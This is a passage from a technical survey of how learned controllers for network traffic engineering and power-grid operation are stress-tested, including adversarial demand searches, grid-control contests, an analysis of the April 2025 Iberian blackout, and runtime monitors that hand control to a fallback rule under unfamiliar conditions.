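| Ordinary: demand 8, other traffic 6 | 64% | 76% | 70% |
| Demand 16, other traffic 6 | 128% | 92% | 110% |
| Demand 16, other traffic 0 | 128% | 32% | 80% |

On an ordinary day, the learned split is only slightly worse than the best one. If demand doubles and nothing else changes, the two paths cannot carry all the traffic, so some overload is unavoidable. If the other traffic also vanishes, perhaps because the site that sent it has lost power, an even split would load each path to only 80 per cent. The learned split instead overloads the north path by 28 per cent and leaves the south path mostly idle.

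No controller could have predicted the change in the first interval. A conventional optimizer would find the even split as soon as the operator had measured the new demands. DOTE would also receive the new demand table, but its training data might have contained nothing like it. DOTE's last layer converts each path's score to a value between 0 and 1. On inputs far from the training data, these values will probably drift towards 0 or 1, whether or not the path has spare capacity.

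Conventional optimizers can also fit one traffic pattern too closely. *No Traffic to Cry* (2026) tested methods that save energy by switching off links. None of the versions optimized for one demand table could reliably handle three others with the same total volume. The versions that ignored demand handled all four without overloading a link.

### How DOTE's designers tested it

Perry and colleagues tested DOTE with noisy demands, older training data and broken links. For the noise test, they multiplied each demand by a random factor between 0.65 and 1.35. With this noise, DOTE's busiest link on GEANT, a European research network, was on average 3.8 per cent busier than the oracle's. In 99 per cent of cases, it was at most 28 per cent busier.

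This noise is mild compared with a real surge. In the two-path example, it could make the busiest path at most 20 per cent busier than necessary, while the surge with no other traffic makes it 60 per cent busier. The noise was also independent for each pair of sites, so much of it cancels out on a link that carries many demands. With 100 equal demands, the link's total load varies by only about 2 per cent. A regional surge, by contrast, raises many demands at once. Perry and colleagues report that customer demands on Microsoft's network can exceed 100 times their average for extended periods. DOTE did well on Microsoft data that presumably contained some of these surges, so it may have learned to handle the kinds that recur.

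DOTE also still performed fairly well as its training data aged. Over four weeks without retraining, its average weekly performance stayed within about 3 per cent of the oracle's on both research networks, but when the goal was to carry as much traffic as possible, the gap on one network grew from 1.6 to 6.2 per cent. The designers concluded that monthly retraining could be enough, and since training takes less than a day, operators could retrain much more often.

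For the failure test, the researchers disabled up to 20 randomly chosen links at a time, in 1,700 combinations on Microsoft's network. DOTE's neural network receives only demands as input, so it can't detect a broken link. The sending site divides the traffic from a broken path among the others in proportion to their existing shares. If three paths carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the traffic and the largest breaks, the other two carry 75 and 25 per cent. Even with this crude repair, DOTE outperformed a conventional system that was given the list of failed links in advance but had to predict demand. Perry and colleagues infer that errors in predicting demand did more harm than the failures.

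That conclusion applies to random failures under ordinary demand. The researchers also excluded any combination of failures that would have split the network into separate parts.

### A rival's test on distant demands

In *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) tested DOTE on less familiar demands while evaluating their own system, Symphony. Some cloud companies divide a WAN into slices with a separate controller for each, so that one faulty controller can't disrupt the whole network. The controllers measure demand independently, so their demand tables differ slightly. Small differences in a linear program's inputs can produce very different solutions, so the controllers may make incompatible plans. In one large cloud network, their allocations diverged by almost 80 per cent in the worst cases, and the researchers found that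 such disagreements can overload links by 30 per cent.

Symphony reduces these jumps by adding a penalty to the quantity that the solver minimizes:

$$\max_e u_e + \lambda \sum_e u_e^2 .$$

The squared term favors spreading traffic over several links and makes the chosen shares change gradually as demands change. Symphony does not use machine learning.

To compare DOTE with Symphony, Devraj and colleagues trained a DOTE model for each slice of a large content provider's WAN. They trained for 50 passes over 300 consecutive demand tables, with random changes to imitate the controllers' measurement differences. They then tested both systems on 100 later tables chosen at random, and on later tables chosen as the farthest from the training average. When the goal was to minimize the load on the busiest link, DOTE did about as well as Symphony on the random tables and worse on the distant ones.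 When the goal was to maximize the traffic carried, Symphony did better on both. The researchers plot these results but don't state the size of the gaps.

The direction of the result is plausible, but the test probably understates how well DOTE would perform in careful use. The 300 training tables cover only one or two days if they were five to ten minutes apart, so they may not have included a weekend. DOTE's designers trained it on tens of thousands of tables. Some test tables may have been months newer than the training tables, which came from the first quarter of a record that seems to have covered six months. The designers had tested DOTE for only four weeks without retraining. Symphony may also have had an advantage, because the simulated errors imitated disagreements between controllers, which are much smaller than the errors a predictor can make in a sudden surge.

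Distance from the training data is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Devraj and colleagues measured it as the Euclidean distance between two demand tables. If every demand rises by half, this distance is large, but every link's utilization also rises by half and the best shares stay the same. A much closer table could need completely different shares if a few demands had moved from one region to another. To find the most harmful demands, a tester should search for the largest gap between the controller's performance and the optimum.

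### MetaOpt: asking a solver for the worst demand

Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, built such a search for hand-written rules. Their tool, MetaOpt, looks for the input *I* that maximizes

$$\text{Optimum}(I) - \text{Heuristic}(I),$$

where each term could be, for example, the total traffic that a method carries. This gap is the regret that ReGuard also maximizes, but MetaOpt chooses a single demand table, while ReGuard chooses a sequence of conditions.

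The problem is difficult because each term is itself the result of an optimization. MetaOpt replaces these inner optimizations with equations and inequalities that only their solutions satisfy, so an ordinary solver can choose the demands and calculate both results together.

The researchers applied MetaOpt to a rule that Microsoft was using on its WAN. To save computing time, the rule sends every small demand along its shortest path and optimizes only the large ones. In one example network, links of capacity 100 connect site 1 to site 2 and site 2 to site 3, and a longer route from site 1 to site 3 has a capacity of 50. Site 1 has 50 units to send to site 3 and 100 to send to site 2, and site 2 has 100 to send to site 3. If 50 units counts as a small demand, the rule sends it through site 2, which leaves only 50 units of capacity for each of the two large demands. The network then carries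 150 units, but it could carry all 250 if the small demand took the longer route.

On a network with 197 sites, MetaOpt found demands for which the rule carried less traffic than the optimum, with a gap equal to 33.9 per cent of the network's total capacity. Restricting the search to more realistic demands, in which few pairs of sites communicate, reduced the gap by less than 1 per cent. The researchers noticed that the rule did badly when small demands had long shortest paths, so they changed it to fix a demand to its shortest path only when that path was short. This cut the gap by a factor of 12.5.

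MetaOpt works only if someone can write the heuristic in a suitable mathematical form, such as a convex optimization problem. DOTE's standard version has 640 ReLU units, so a solver might have to consider up to 2<sup>640</sup> combinations of their states.

### Following the slope of a learned system

A search can avoid those combinations by using slopes. Training uses the slope of DOTE's result with respect to its weights. A tester can instead keep the weights fixed and calculate the slope with respect to the demands, which shows how to change the demands to make the busiest link busier. The tester is looking for the largest gap between DOTE's result and the optimum, so they also need to know how the optimum changes with the demands.

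*MetaEase*, which analyzes the source code of hand-written heuristics, shows how to combine the two. It calculates the slope of the gap by subtracting the heuristic's slope from the optimum's. For the optimum, it uses the solver's dual values, which show how much the best result would change if a demand rose slightly, so it doesn't have to re-solve the whole problem at each step. For the heuristic, it runs the code on nearby inputs and fits a smooth curve to the results.

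A slope search can stop at a small local peak, so its starting point matters. In a small routing example, a simpler search ran for 20 minutes from each of four random starting points and found no gap. From a hand-picked starting point, it found a gap of almost 400 units in five minutes, on a network whose links each carried 100. *MetaEase* therefore looks for starting points that make the program take different branches, and this uncovered gaps up to 44 times larger than random starts did. Random sampling evidently doesn't work well against every kind of controller, though it did against Sage.

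*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (2024), by Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, proposes a "gray-box" analyzer for systems that contain neural networks, which uses some knowledge of how the system works but doesn't need an exact model of every part. The researchers found that a state-of-the-art learned traffic-engineering system could underperform the optimum by a factor of six, which they say is much worse than its designers had found. Michael Schapira, who took part in this search for worst cases, also helped design the learned routing system DOTE. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator*, by Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, has since applied a two-level search like MetaOpt's to a cloud system in which several learned models interact.

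Like Pensieve's regret in the ReGuard tests, the factor of six is not a failure rate and may partly reflect the controller's lack of information about the future. An analyzer that can choose the recent demands and the next ones separately can follow a quiet hour with an unpredictable surge. To test whether a controller responds badly to a surge that already appears in its input, a tester could require the next demand table to resemble the latest one.

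### When a failure causes the surge

A controller can pass separate tests for surges and broken links and still overload a path when both happen together. Suppose three paths have a capacity of 10 each and carry no other traffic, and the controller's shares are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If demand doubles from 8 to 16, the busiest path carries 9.6 units, which is within capacity. If demand stays at 8 and the path with the largest share breaks, the proportional repair divides the traffic three to one between the remaining paths, and the busier one carries 6 units. If demand doubles and that path also breaks, the same repair puts 12 units on a path that can carry 10, although an even split would put only 8 on each.

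Demand surges and broken links often have a common cause. Perry and colleagues list outages as one reason for volatile demand, because outages make traffic enter or leave the WAN at different sites. Failures can also occur in groups that random link tests rarely produce. In July 2026, a fault in Microsoft's Azure cloud withdrew routes from many devices at once and disrupted traffic into and out of its West US region. According to Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), automated checks had assessed each device individually, because the designers had never expected a request to isolate a whole data center's devices.

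Designers of learned systems have started to take failures more seriously. Perry and colleagues suggested breaking random links during training. *ReWeave* (2025) combines learned routing with a way of recovering from link failures, but it tests changes in demand with the same kind of random noise that DOTE's designers used. *NeuroRisk* (2026) presents a neural system that considers the risk of failures when it chooses shares. One of its tests changed the mix of failures, and another added noise of up to 30 per cent to demands. Neither kind of noise imitates a surge caused by the failure of a particular link.

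*Raha* is the most direct search for harmful combinations of failures and traffic shifts, though it studies conventional traffic engineering. It uses MetaOpt to look for the probable combinations that degrade a network most. On Microsoft's production WAN and several public network maps, it found degradation up to twice as severe as that found by tools that consider at most two failures. It compares the damaged network with the healthy one, so its figures include losses that no way of splitting traffic could have prevented. This suits its purpose of showing operators where to add capacity, but a test of a learned controller would need to compare the controller's routing with the best routing on the same damaged network.

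Operators can make that comparison during an emergency, because a solver can calculate the best shares for any measured demand table. On Microsoft's WAN, the solver took about a second and DOTE took 0.2 seconds. An operator who revises the shares every few minutes could therefore run both and use the solver's answer whenever DOTE's is much worse on the latest demands. In the two-path example, the operator would see 128 per cent against 80 after the first bad interval. This check would be less practical on networks with thousands of sites, where a solver can take several minutes, and it would depend on the operator still receiving accurate measurements from the damaged region.

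## Power grids: controllers trained on simulated cascades, and the Iberian blackout

The operator of a data network can choose what share of the traffic takes each path, but the operator of a power grid can't, because electricity divides among all the available lines according to their electrical properties. To change the flow on one line, the grid operator has to disconnect or reconnect a line, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or pay power stations to produce more or less. Switching lines and rearranging substations cost almost nothing, and researchers have trained controllers to do both during simulated outages. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 unfolded in a way that those simulations were not built to produce.

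### How an outage spreads

Suppose three identical lines connect some power stations to a city, and each can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). If the city uses 240 MW, each line carries 80. When lightning disables one line, the other two carry 120 each and begin to overheat. Protective equipment disconnects one of them before it is damaged. The last line then carries all 240 MW and soon disconnects too, leaving the city without power.

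Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, under which a grid of N components must stay within its limits after the loss of any one of them. In the example, the rule caps the flow at 200 MW, because two lines can carry that much. After one loss, the operator has to repair the line or cut the flow to 100 MW, because a second loss would put all 200 MW on a single line. An N-k rule covers *k* losses at once, but the permitted flow falls quickly as *k* rises. N-2 would allow only 100 MW from the start, a third of what the lines can carry together.

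Checking an N-k rule also takes much more computation as *k* grows. One standard test grid has 186 lines, and the number of ways to lose *k* of them at once is $\binom{186}{k}$. The times below assume each simulation takes a hundredth of a second.

| Lines lost at once | Combinations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 17,205 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 3 hours |
| 4 | 48,277,230 | 5.6 days |

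These counts are for a single pattern of supply and demand, which changes within minutes. By the time a computer finished checking the sets of four, its results would be about a week out of date.

### Contests on a simulated grid

In 2019 RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reviews the contests and the research that grew out of them. Contestants use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that advances in five-minute steps. At each step, a controller observes the grid and may change one line and one substation. For example, it can split a substation in two by connecting some of its lines to one metal bar and the rest to another, which changes how power flows through the surrounding grid.

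A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects automatically, and the controller can't reconnect it for the next ten steps. The run ends in failure if any generator or group of customers loses its connection. The first contest used a grid with 14 buses, which are the points where lines, generators and customers connect. By 2020 the contest grid had 36 substations and about 65,000 possible actions.

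Simple rules have done well in these contests. Most entries use the learned policy only when some line is close to its limit, typically at about 95 per cent of capacity, and reconnect lines by a fixed rule. Only one prominent entry, a joint winner in 2019, chose its actions without trying them in the simulator first. In 2021 the runner-up simulated each of 208 actions and picked the one that put the lowest load on the busiest line. The second- and third-placed teams in 2022 used no learned policy. The second-placed team had tried RL but could not improve on its brute-force search.

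### An opponent that cuts lines

Some later contests added an "opponent", a program that disconnects lines during the run. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues, 2025) used one on the 14-bus grid. This opponent disconnected one of four lines at random, without timing its attacks to do the most harm. The line stayed out of service for four hours, and there was a 12-hour cooldown between attacks.

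Lines on a real grid fail much less often than this. The opponent makes rare outages frequent, much as a tilted simulator does in importance sampling, but researchers don't correct their results for this. They can therefore use the results to compare controllers under stress, but not to estimate how often a controller would fail in normal operation.

The table shows how many steps each controller survived on average, out of 8,064, which is 28 days.

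| Controller | No opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1,528 | 350 |
| Single learned policy | 6,744 | 517 |
| Greedy rule | 7,717 | 622 |
| Greedy proposals, learned coordinator | 7,854 | 924 |
| Learned proposals, learned coordinator | 7,511 | 1,122 |

The greedy rule simulates every action one step ahead and picks the one that minimizes the load on the most heavily loaded line. It beat the single learned policy in both conditions, even though de Mol and colleagues reported the learned policy's best training run. With the opponent, the greedy rule kept the grid running for 2.2 days and the learned policy for 1.8.

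Splitting up the task helped. In the last two rows, a separate controller for each part of the grid proposes an action, and a learned coordinator picks one. The fully learned version lasted 3.9 days under attack, which is still only 14 per cent of the full run. The greedy rule ignores everything beyond the next five minutes, so a coordinator that has learned something about later consequences can improve on it. The result for greedy proposals is less certain, because the researchers had enough computing power to finish only two of the ten training runs for that version.

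van der Sar and colleagues ran their own tests on the same grid. With an opponent, no controller finished a single run. The greedy rule survived 9.0 per cent of the steps, and an ordinary learned policy survived 4.7 per cent. A policy that combined the best design choices from all their experiments reached 8.6 per cent.

They also trained a policy against the opponent. This raised survival under attack from 4.7 to 5.7 per cent but lowered survival in ordinary conditions from 87 to 58 per cent. The two policies had somewhat different training settings, so the opponent may not explain the whole drop. Still, few operators would accept such a large drop in ordinary conditions to gain one percentage point under attack.

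The researchers suspect that the test was too harsh. An earlier study had found that the grid becomes almost impossible to run when certain lines are out. As with the dead link, calculating regret would require the best achievable survival time, which nobody has worked out for this opponent, so a survival rate of 9 per cent might be poor or close to the best possible.

Learned policies are much faster than greedy rules. On the 14-bus grid, the greedy rule took about 365 milliseconds to try its 133 actions, while the learned policy took 2 milliseconds. At the same speed per action, trying 65,000 actions would take three minutes of a five-minute step, and each simulation of a larger grid takes longer. Contestants who use greedy rules on large grids therefore first cut the list of actions to a few hundred or a few thousand, which might remove the action that a rare emergency requires.

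### Switching lines during a cascade

The L2RPN controllers mostly try to prevent a cascade. In *Adaptive Line Switching for Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems*, Sami, Biswas and Naeini (2026) trained controllers to deliberately disconnect more lines to limit a cascade that has already started.

Disconnecting a line can relieve an overload because power doesn't divide between lines according to their capacity. Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, can carry 60 MW and 100 MW, but B has twice A's reactance, a measure of how strongly a line opposes alternating current. If they carry 99 MW together, 66 MW flows through A and 33 MW through B, so A is overloaded while B uses only about a third of its capacity. Disconnecting A sends all 99 MW through B, which is within its limit. But B then has only 1 MW of spare capacity, and losing it would cut the connection completely.

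Sami and colleagues tested six learned policies on three standard grids. For each grid, they simulated 500 cascades, each starting with the loss of two random lines, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. After each failure, the policy could disconnect one line or do nothing. The best policy, Graph PPO, combined a common reinforcement learning algorithm with a neural network that uses information about how the lines are connected.

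| Test grid | Lines lost, no action | Lines lost, Graph PPO | Reduction in lines lost | Reduction in load lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses, 46 lines | 19.2 | 16.2 | 15.7% | 27.8% |
| 57 buses, 80 lines | 26.3 | 20.9 | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| 118 buses, 186 lines | 102.3 | 87.4 | 14.5% | 4.8% |

The count of lost lines includes those that the policy itself disconnected. On the largest grid, the count varied so little between scenarios that a reduction of 15 lines can't be due to chance. But customers there benefited little, since the grid lost almost as much load as it would have without intervention.

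The other five learned policies did worse than no action on the largest grid, losing between 104 and 116 lines on average. All five lost slightly fewer lines than no action on the smallest grid, so an operator who chose one based on that result would have made a cascade on the largest grid worse.

The hand-written rule in the comparison did even worse, with 153 lines lost. It disconnects the line whose removal would disturb the others least, and it seems to do this after every failure, even when leaving the grid alone would be better. The greedy rule from the L2RPN contests, which beat the single learned policies in both 14-bus studies, would have been a much stronger baseline. Without that comparison, the line-switching results don't show how much of the gain required learning.

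The scenarios may also be unrepresentative. Those for the largest grid covered 500 pairs of lines, about 3 per cent of the 17,205 possible pairs. Without intervention, every test scenario on that grid ended with between 97 and 108 lines lost. Real blackouts vary greatly in size, and on a grid with normal reserves most double outages should do little harm. The simulated grid may have been running close to its limits, or the researchers may have kept only scenarios that led to large cascades. In either case, the policy had little training in recognizing harmless double outages, where an unnecessary switch could itself do damage.

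### Simulating each action before taking it

A safety shield checks a controller's proposed action before the grid carries it out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes one built for Grid2Op. It simulates the action one step ahead and, if any line would be loaded above 98 per cent of its limit, rejects the action and leaves the grid unchanged.

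Malik tested the shield on the 14-bus grid with forced line outages, in 20 runs of at most 200 steps. The unshielded policy kept the grid running for 50 steps on average. With the shield, which rejected about 24 actions per run, the average rose to 158. A two-level controller, in which the learned policy proposes only broad changes to the network, lasted all 200 steps with the same shield.

The shield clearly helped, but it did not keep the grid within its limits. When it was paired with the ordinary policy, the most heavily loaded line still reached 114 per cent on average. A shield can block a controller's actions but can't stop a line from failing, and if that failure overloads another line, doing nothing leaves the overload in place. The two-level controller triggered the shield only once in every four runs, so most of its further improvement must have come from proposing better actions.

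By the rule of three, 20 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 15 per cent. Each run was also short, less than 17 hours of simulated time if the steps were the usual five minutes. On a larger grid that the policies had not been trained on, all four versions, including the one with neither addition, survived the full 200 steps, so that test was too easy to show whether the shield helps a grid survive.

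Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead can miss an overload that develops later. A more serious limitation is that the shield predicted the outcome of each action with the same simulator that then determined the outcome, so its predictions were far more accurate than any operator could expect from a model of a real grid. If the model leaves out a way the grid can fail, the shield will approve actions that lead to that failure.

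### The collapse of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on a mild, sunny Monday. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls the event the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years, and the first with an overvoltage cascade.

Reactive power is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing work. A surplus raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. A long line produces reactive power whenever it is switched on, but it also absorbs some, in proportion to the square of its current. Suppose a line produces 60 units and absorbs 60 when carrying 600 MW. At 300 MW its current is about half as large, so it absorbs only 15 units, leaving a surplus of 45. Lightly loaded lines therefore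 raise the voltage.

The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Later in the morning, power and voltage oscillated across the grid, and the Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with agreed measures. These measures also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, but it was still within its permitted range.

Spain had several means of bringing the voltage down, and all of them fell short:

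- Shunt reactors are large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators had disconnected some of them while the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch the rest by hand, which took too long.
- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.
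- Some conventional power stations absorbed less than the rules required. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, adds that the number of large generators able to control voltage was the lowest in recent years.

Then power stations began to disconnect.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada after a transformer trips |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
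| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The whole sequence took 24 seconds. The three disconnections in the table totalled 2,010 MW, about 8 per cent of the 25,638 MW of load that Spain lost, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Portugal lost another 5,900 MW. Restoring supply took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

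Each power station that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to operate at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien writes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, so the margin was at most 5 kV. Suppose the voltage is 439.5 kV and each of ten power stations is holding it down by 1 kV. If one disconnects for an unrelated reason, the voltage rises to 440.5 kV, which is above the 440 kV limit at which the other nine can disconnect.

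ENTSO-E found that the automatic emergency plans in Spain and Portugal activated but could not stop a collapse of this kind. The plans disconnect customers to compensate for lost generation, which helps when the frequency is falling. But with fewer customers, the lines carry less power, which tends to push the voltage even higher.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the accumulated circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It had an interest in that conclusion because its own grid had failed, but the basic point is sound. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of one component at a time, and in the blackout many power stations disconnected for the same reason.

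ENTSO-E blames the blackout on a combination of conventional settings, operating rules and manual switching, and found no single root cause. It does not attribute the blackout to a learned controller. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanations that Spain had too much renewable energy or too little inertia (the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in frequency).

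An extract from the final report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026) shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so on that scale Spain had no overvoltage violation before it lost its whole grid. Officials use the scale to classify incidents afterwards, not to raise alarms, but an alarm with the same delay would have missed the overvoltage.

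### A failure that the simulator cannot produce

Could the line-switching study have revealed a danger like this if Sami and colleagues had drawn more scenarios? The equations of their simulator show that it could not. If line losses are ignored, the power that flows from bus *i* to bus *j* is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{V_i V_j}{x_{ij}} \sin(\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where *V* is the voltage at each bus relative to its normal value, θ describes the timing of the voltage wave, and $x_{ij}$ is the line's reactance. Sami and colleagues used a common simplification named DC power flow, which sets every *V* to 1 and replaces the sine with the angle itself:

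$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}.$$

The simplified equations are linear, so a computer can solve them quickly and reliably, and they are reasonably accurate for overloaded lines. But they leave out reactive power and fix the voltage at 1 at every bus, so no pattern of outages can raise it to 1.1. A tester could run all 48 million sets of four lines and would find no overvoltage cascades, whatever the risk on a real grid.

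In the DC model, the first disconnections in Spain might have looked like an improvement, because they would have reduced the load on the lines carrying power out of the southwest.

The policies of Sami and colleagues have the same blind spot. They receive the flow on each line, the power entering and leaving at its ends, and which lines are still connected, but no voltages. In an overvoltage emergency, these inputs might look like those of a quiet day until power stations began to disconnect, so even a monitor that checked for unfamiliar inputs would have little to detect before then.

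Results from ordinary test runs can lead designers to leave voltage out of a controller's inputs. Van der Sar and colleagues found that a policy given only the loading of each line completed 93 per cent of ordinary runs, compared with 78 per cent for one that also received voltages and many other inputs.

Grid2Op is more realistic in this respect. Malik describes it as modelling alternating-current power flow, so its voltages can vary. But the simulator's own rules control voltage, so a controller can neither learn to do it nor fail at it. Van der Sar and colleagues describe rules that disconnect overloaded lines, but none that disconnects a power station when the voltage is too high. A five-minute step is also more than 12 times as long as the entire sequence in Spain.

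The usual hand-written additions to L2RPN controllers could also be unhelpful. A controller that acts only when a line reaches 95 per cent of its capacity may do nothing while the voltage rises, because voltage tends to be high when lines are lightly loaded. A rule that reconnects every line as soon as possible could add to the surplus of reactive power.

Engineers also have dynamic simulators, which calculate voltages and generators' responses many times a second. These can simulate an overvoltage cascade if they have accurate data about the equipment. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Some generators smaller than 1 MW, such as rooftop solar panels, also disconnected, according to evidence from a single inverter company. In a dynamic simulation based on the official settings, power stations would have disconnected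 at the wrong voltages, and the grid might have survived.

Such data can be hard to obtain even after a disaster. About six months after the blackout, Modern Power Systems reported that investigators were still missing information from Spanish distributors and generating companies. Someone testing a learned controller before the blackout would have had less authority to demand that information.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the Iberian event as the first in continental Europe's main grid in which a chain of generator disconnections and rising voltage led to a blackout. A list of that grid's past blackouts would therefore not have included one like it. Such blackouts may not stay unusual, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E had also found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

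A more useful precaution is to list what a simulator holds fixed. For the line-switching study, the list would include the voltage at every bus and the settings of every power station. The tests can't reveal failures that depend on a change in any item on the list. An engineer can then judge which of these failures are plausible on a particular grid and test for them with a slower, more detailed model.

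### Advising and acting

Researchers still mostly treat learned controllers for transmission grids as advisers to human operators. RTE started the L2RPN contests to find out how RL could support its control rooms. In 2021 the contest also scored the controllers on whether they raised an alarm early enough before they failed for a person to step in. Too many alarms used up a limited budget for the operator's attention.

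de Mol and colleagues, whose team includes staff of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, describe the aim as assisting human dispatchers. They also cite GridOptions, a tool for choosing switching actions a day ahead to relieve congestion. Malik lists trials with human operators as a step still to be taken before deployment. None of the studies of learned controllers described here reports a learned policy that switches lines on a live transmission grid without human approval.

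Grid operators do let other software act without human approval. Protective relays disconnect equipment, and emergency plans cut off customers, automatically. Both follow fixed, hand-written rules that engineers can inspect, although in Spain inspection had evidently not corrected all the settings. ENTSO-E recommends changes that extend this kind of automation, such as power stations that respond to voltage automatically and emergency plans that account for fast voltage changes. These changes do not depend on machine learning.

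Keeping a person in charge limits the harm a bad learned policy can do, but it also means the policy can't help in a collapse that takes 24 seconds. A learned adviser might have recommended connecting more reactors earlier, between 10:30 and 12:32, while staff still had time to switch them, but only if its designers had trained it on a simulator in which the voltage could rise.

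## Detecting unfamiliar conditions while a controller is running

A grid that collapses in 24 seconds leaves no time for an engineer to notice that a controller is misbehaving and take over, so an automatic check has to do both. Engineers often build such checks on the Simplex architecture, in which a runtime monitor switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler, safer one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that designers must work out the switching rule separately for each system. With a learned controller, the rule has to detect conditions in which the policy has become unreliable, and designers usually have no record of what those conditions look like.

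### Three alarm signals for Pensieve

Aurora's designers suggested a monitor of this kind in 2018, and three of them later tried the idea on video streaming. In *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) used Pensieve as the learned policy and the hand-written buffer rule as the fallback. Two of their six sets of throughput traces came from real mobile networks, 3G in Norway and 4G in Belgium, and they generated the other four by drawing throughputs at random from fixed distributions. They trained Pensieve separately on each set and tested it on all six, which gave six matched combinations and 30 mismatched ones.

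The first alarm signal is whether the input differs from the training data. After each chunk, the monitor calculates the mean and standard deviation of the last ten throughputs. It groups the five latest pairs (30 for the artificial traces) into a sample and passes it to a one-class support vector machine, which has learned a boundary around most of the training data. If three samples in a row fall outside the boundary, the buffer rule takes over.

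The second signal is disagreement among copies of the policy. The researchers trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random starting weights. For each chunk, every copy gives a probability $p_i(a)$ to each version *a* of the video. The monitor discards the two copies farthest from the average and calculates

$$U_\pi = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_a p_i(a) \ln \frac{p_i(a)}{\bar p(a)},$$

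where $\bar p$ is the average of the remaining three. If all three give the same probabilities, the result is 0. If two are certain of the smallest version and one is certain of the sharpest, it is about 1.9.

The third signal is disagreement among estimates of future reward. Pensieve's training also produces a value function, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect from the current state onward. The researchers trained five value functions for a single policy, again discarded the two estimates farthest from the average, and added up the distances of the other three from their mean. Remaining estimates of 40, 41 and 42 give a total of 2, while −10, 40 and 90 give 100.

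For the second and third signals, the monitor switches to the buffer rule when the *variance* of the disagreement over the last five chunks stays above a threshold for long enough. Taken literally, this rule would miss a case where the copies disagreed strongly but by the same amount at every chunk, because the variance would be zero.

To make the comparison fair, Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three monitored versions of Pensieve performed equally well on familiar traces. On those traces, monitoring made Pensieve perform worse, though still better than the buffer rule. On unfamiliar traces, unmonitored Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer rule and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random.

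| Signal | Training time | Results on the 30 mismatched combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of input | Under 8 seconds | Best worst case and best mean |
| Disagreement among policies | About 8 hours per copy | Far lower worst case; mean below random choice |
| Disagreement among reward estimates | About 4 hours per estimate | Best maximum |

Monitoring with any of the three signals improved on unmonitored Pensieve in the worst case, the mean and the median. Rotman and colleagues suspect that policy disagreement did badly because separately trained copies can learn different but equally good policies. The copies would then disagree even on familiar links, and the threshold would have to be so high that the monitor missed real problems. This explanation conflicts with the assumption that good agents make similar decisions, which Amir and colleagues relied on to select Aurora agents. The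 reward estimates avoid the problem because they are all for the same policy.

The signal that needed the least computation was also the safest. However, each mismatched session used unfamiliar traces throughout, so the experiments did not measure how quickly a monitor detects a change partway through a session. An operator who expected mostly unfamiliar conditions could run the buffer rule all the time, without a monitor.

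### Later monitors

Newer monitors for robots combine these signals. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) adds up how unfamiliar a robot's observations are over a sliding window and combines the total with the uncertainty of the robot's actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that another monitor, Sentinel, detects more than 97 per cent of previously unknown failures in a set of robot tasks.

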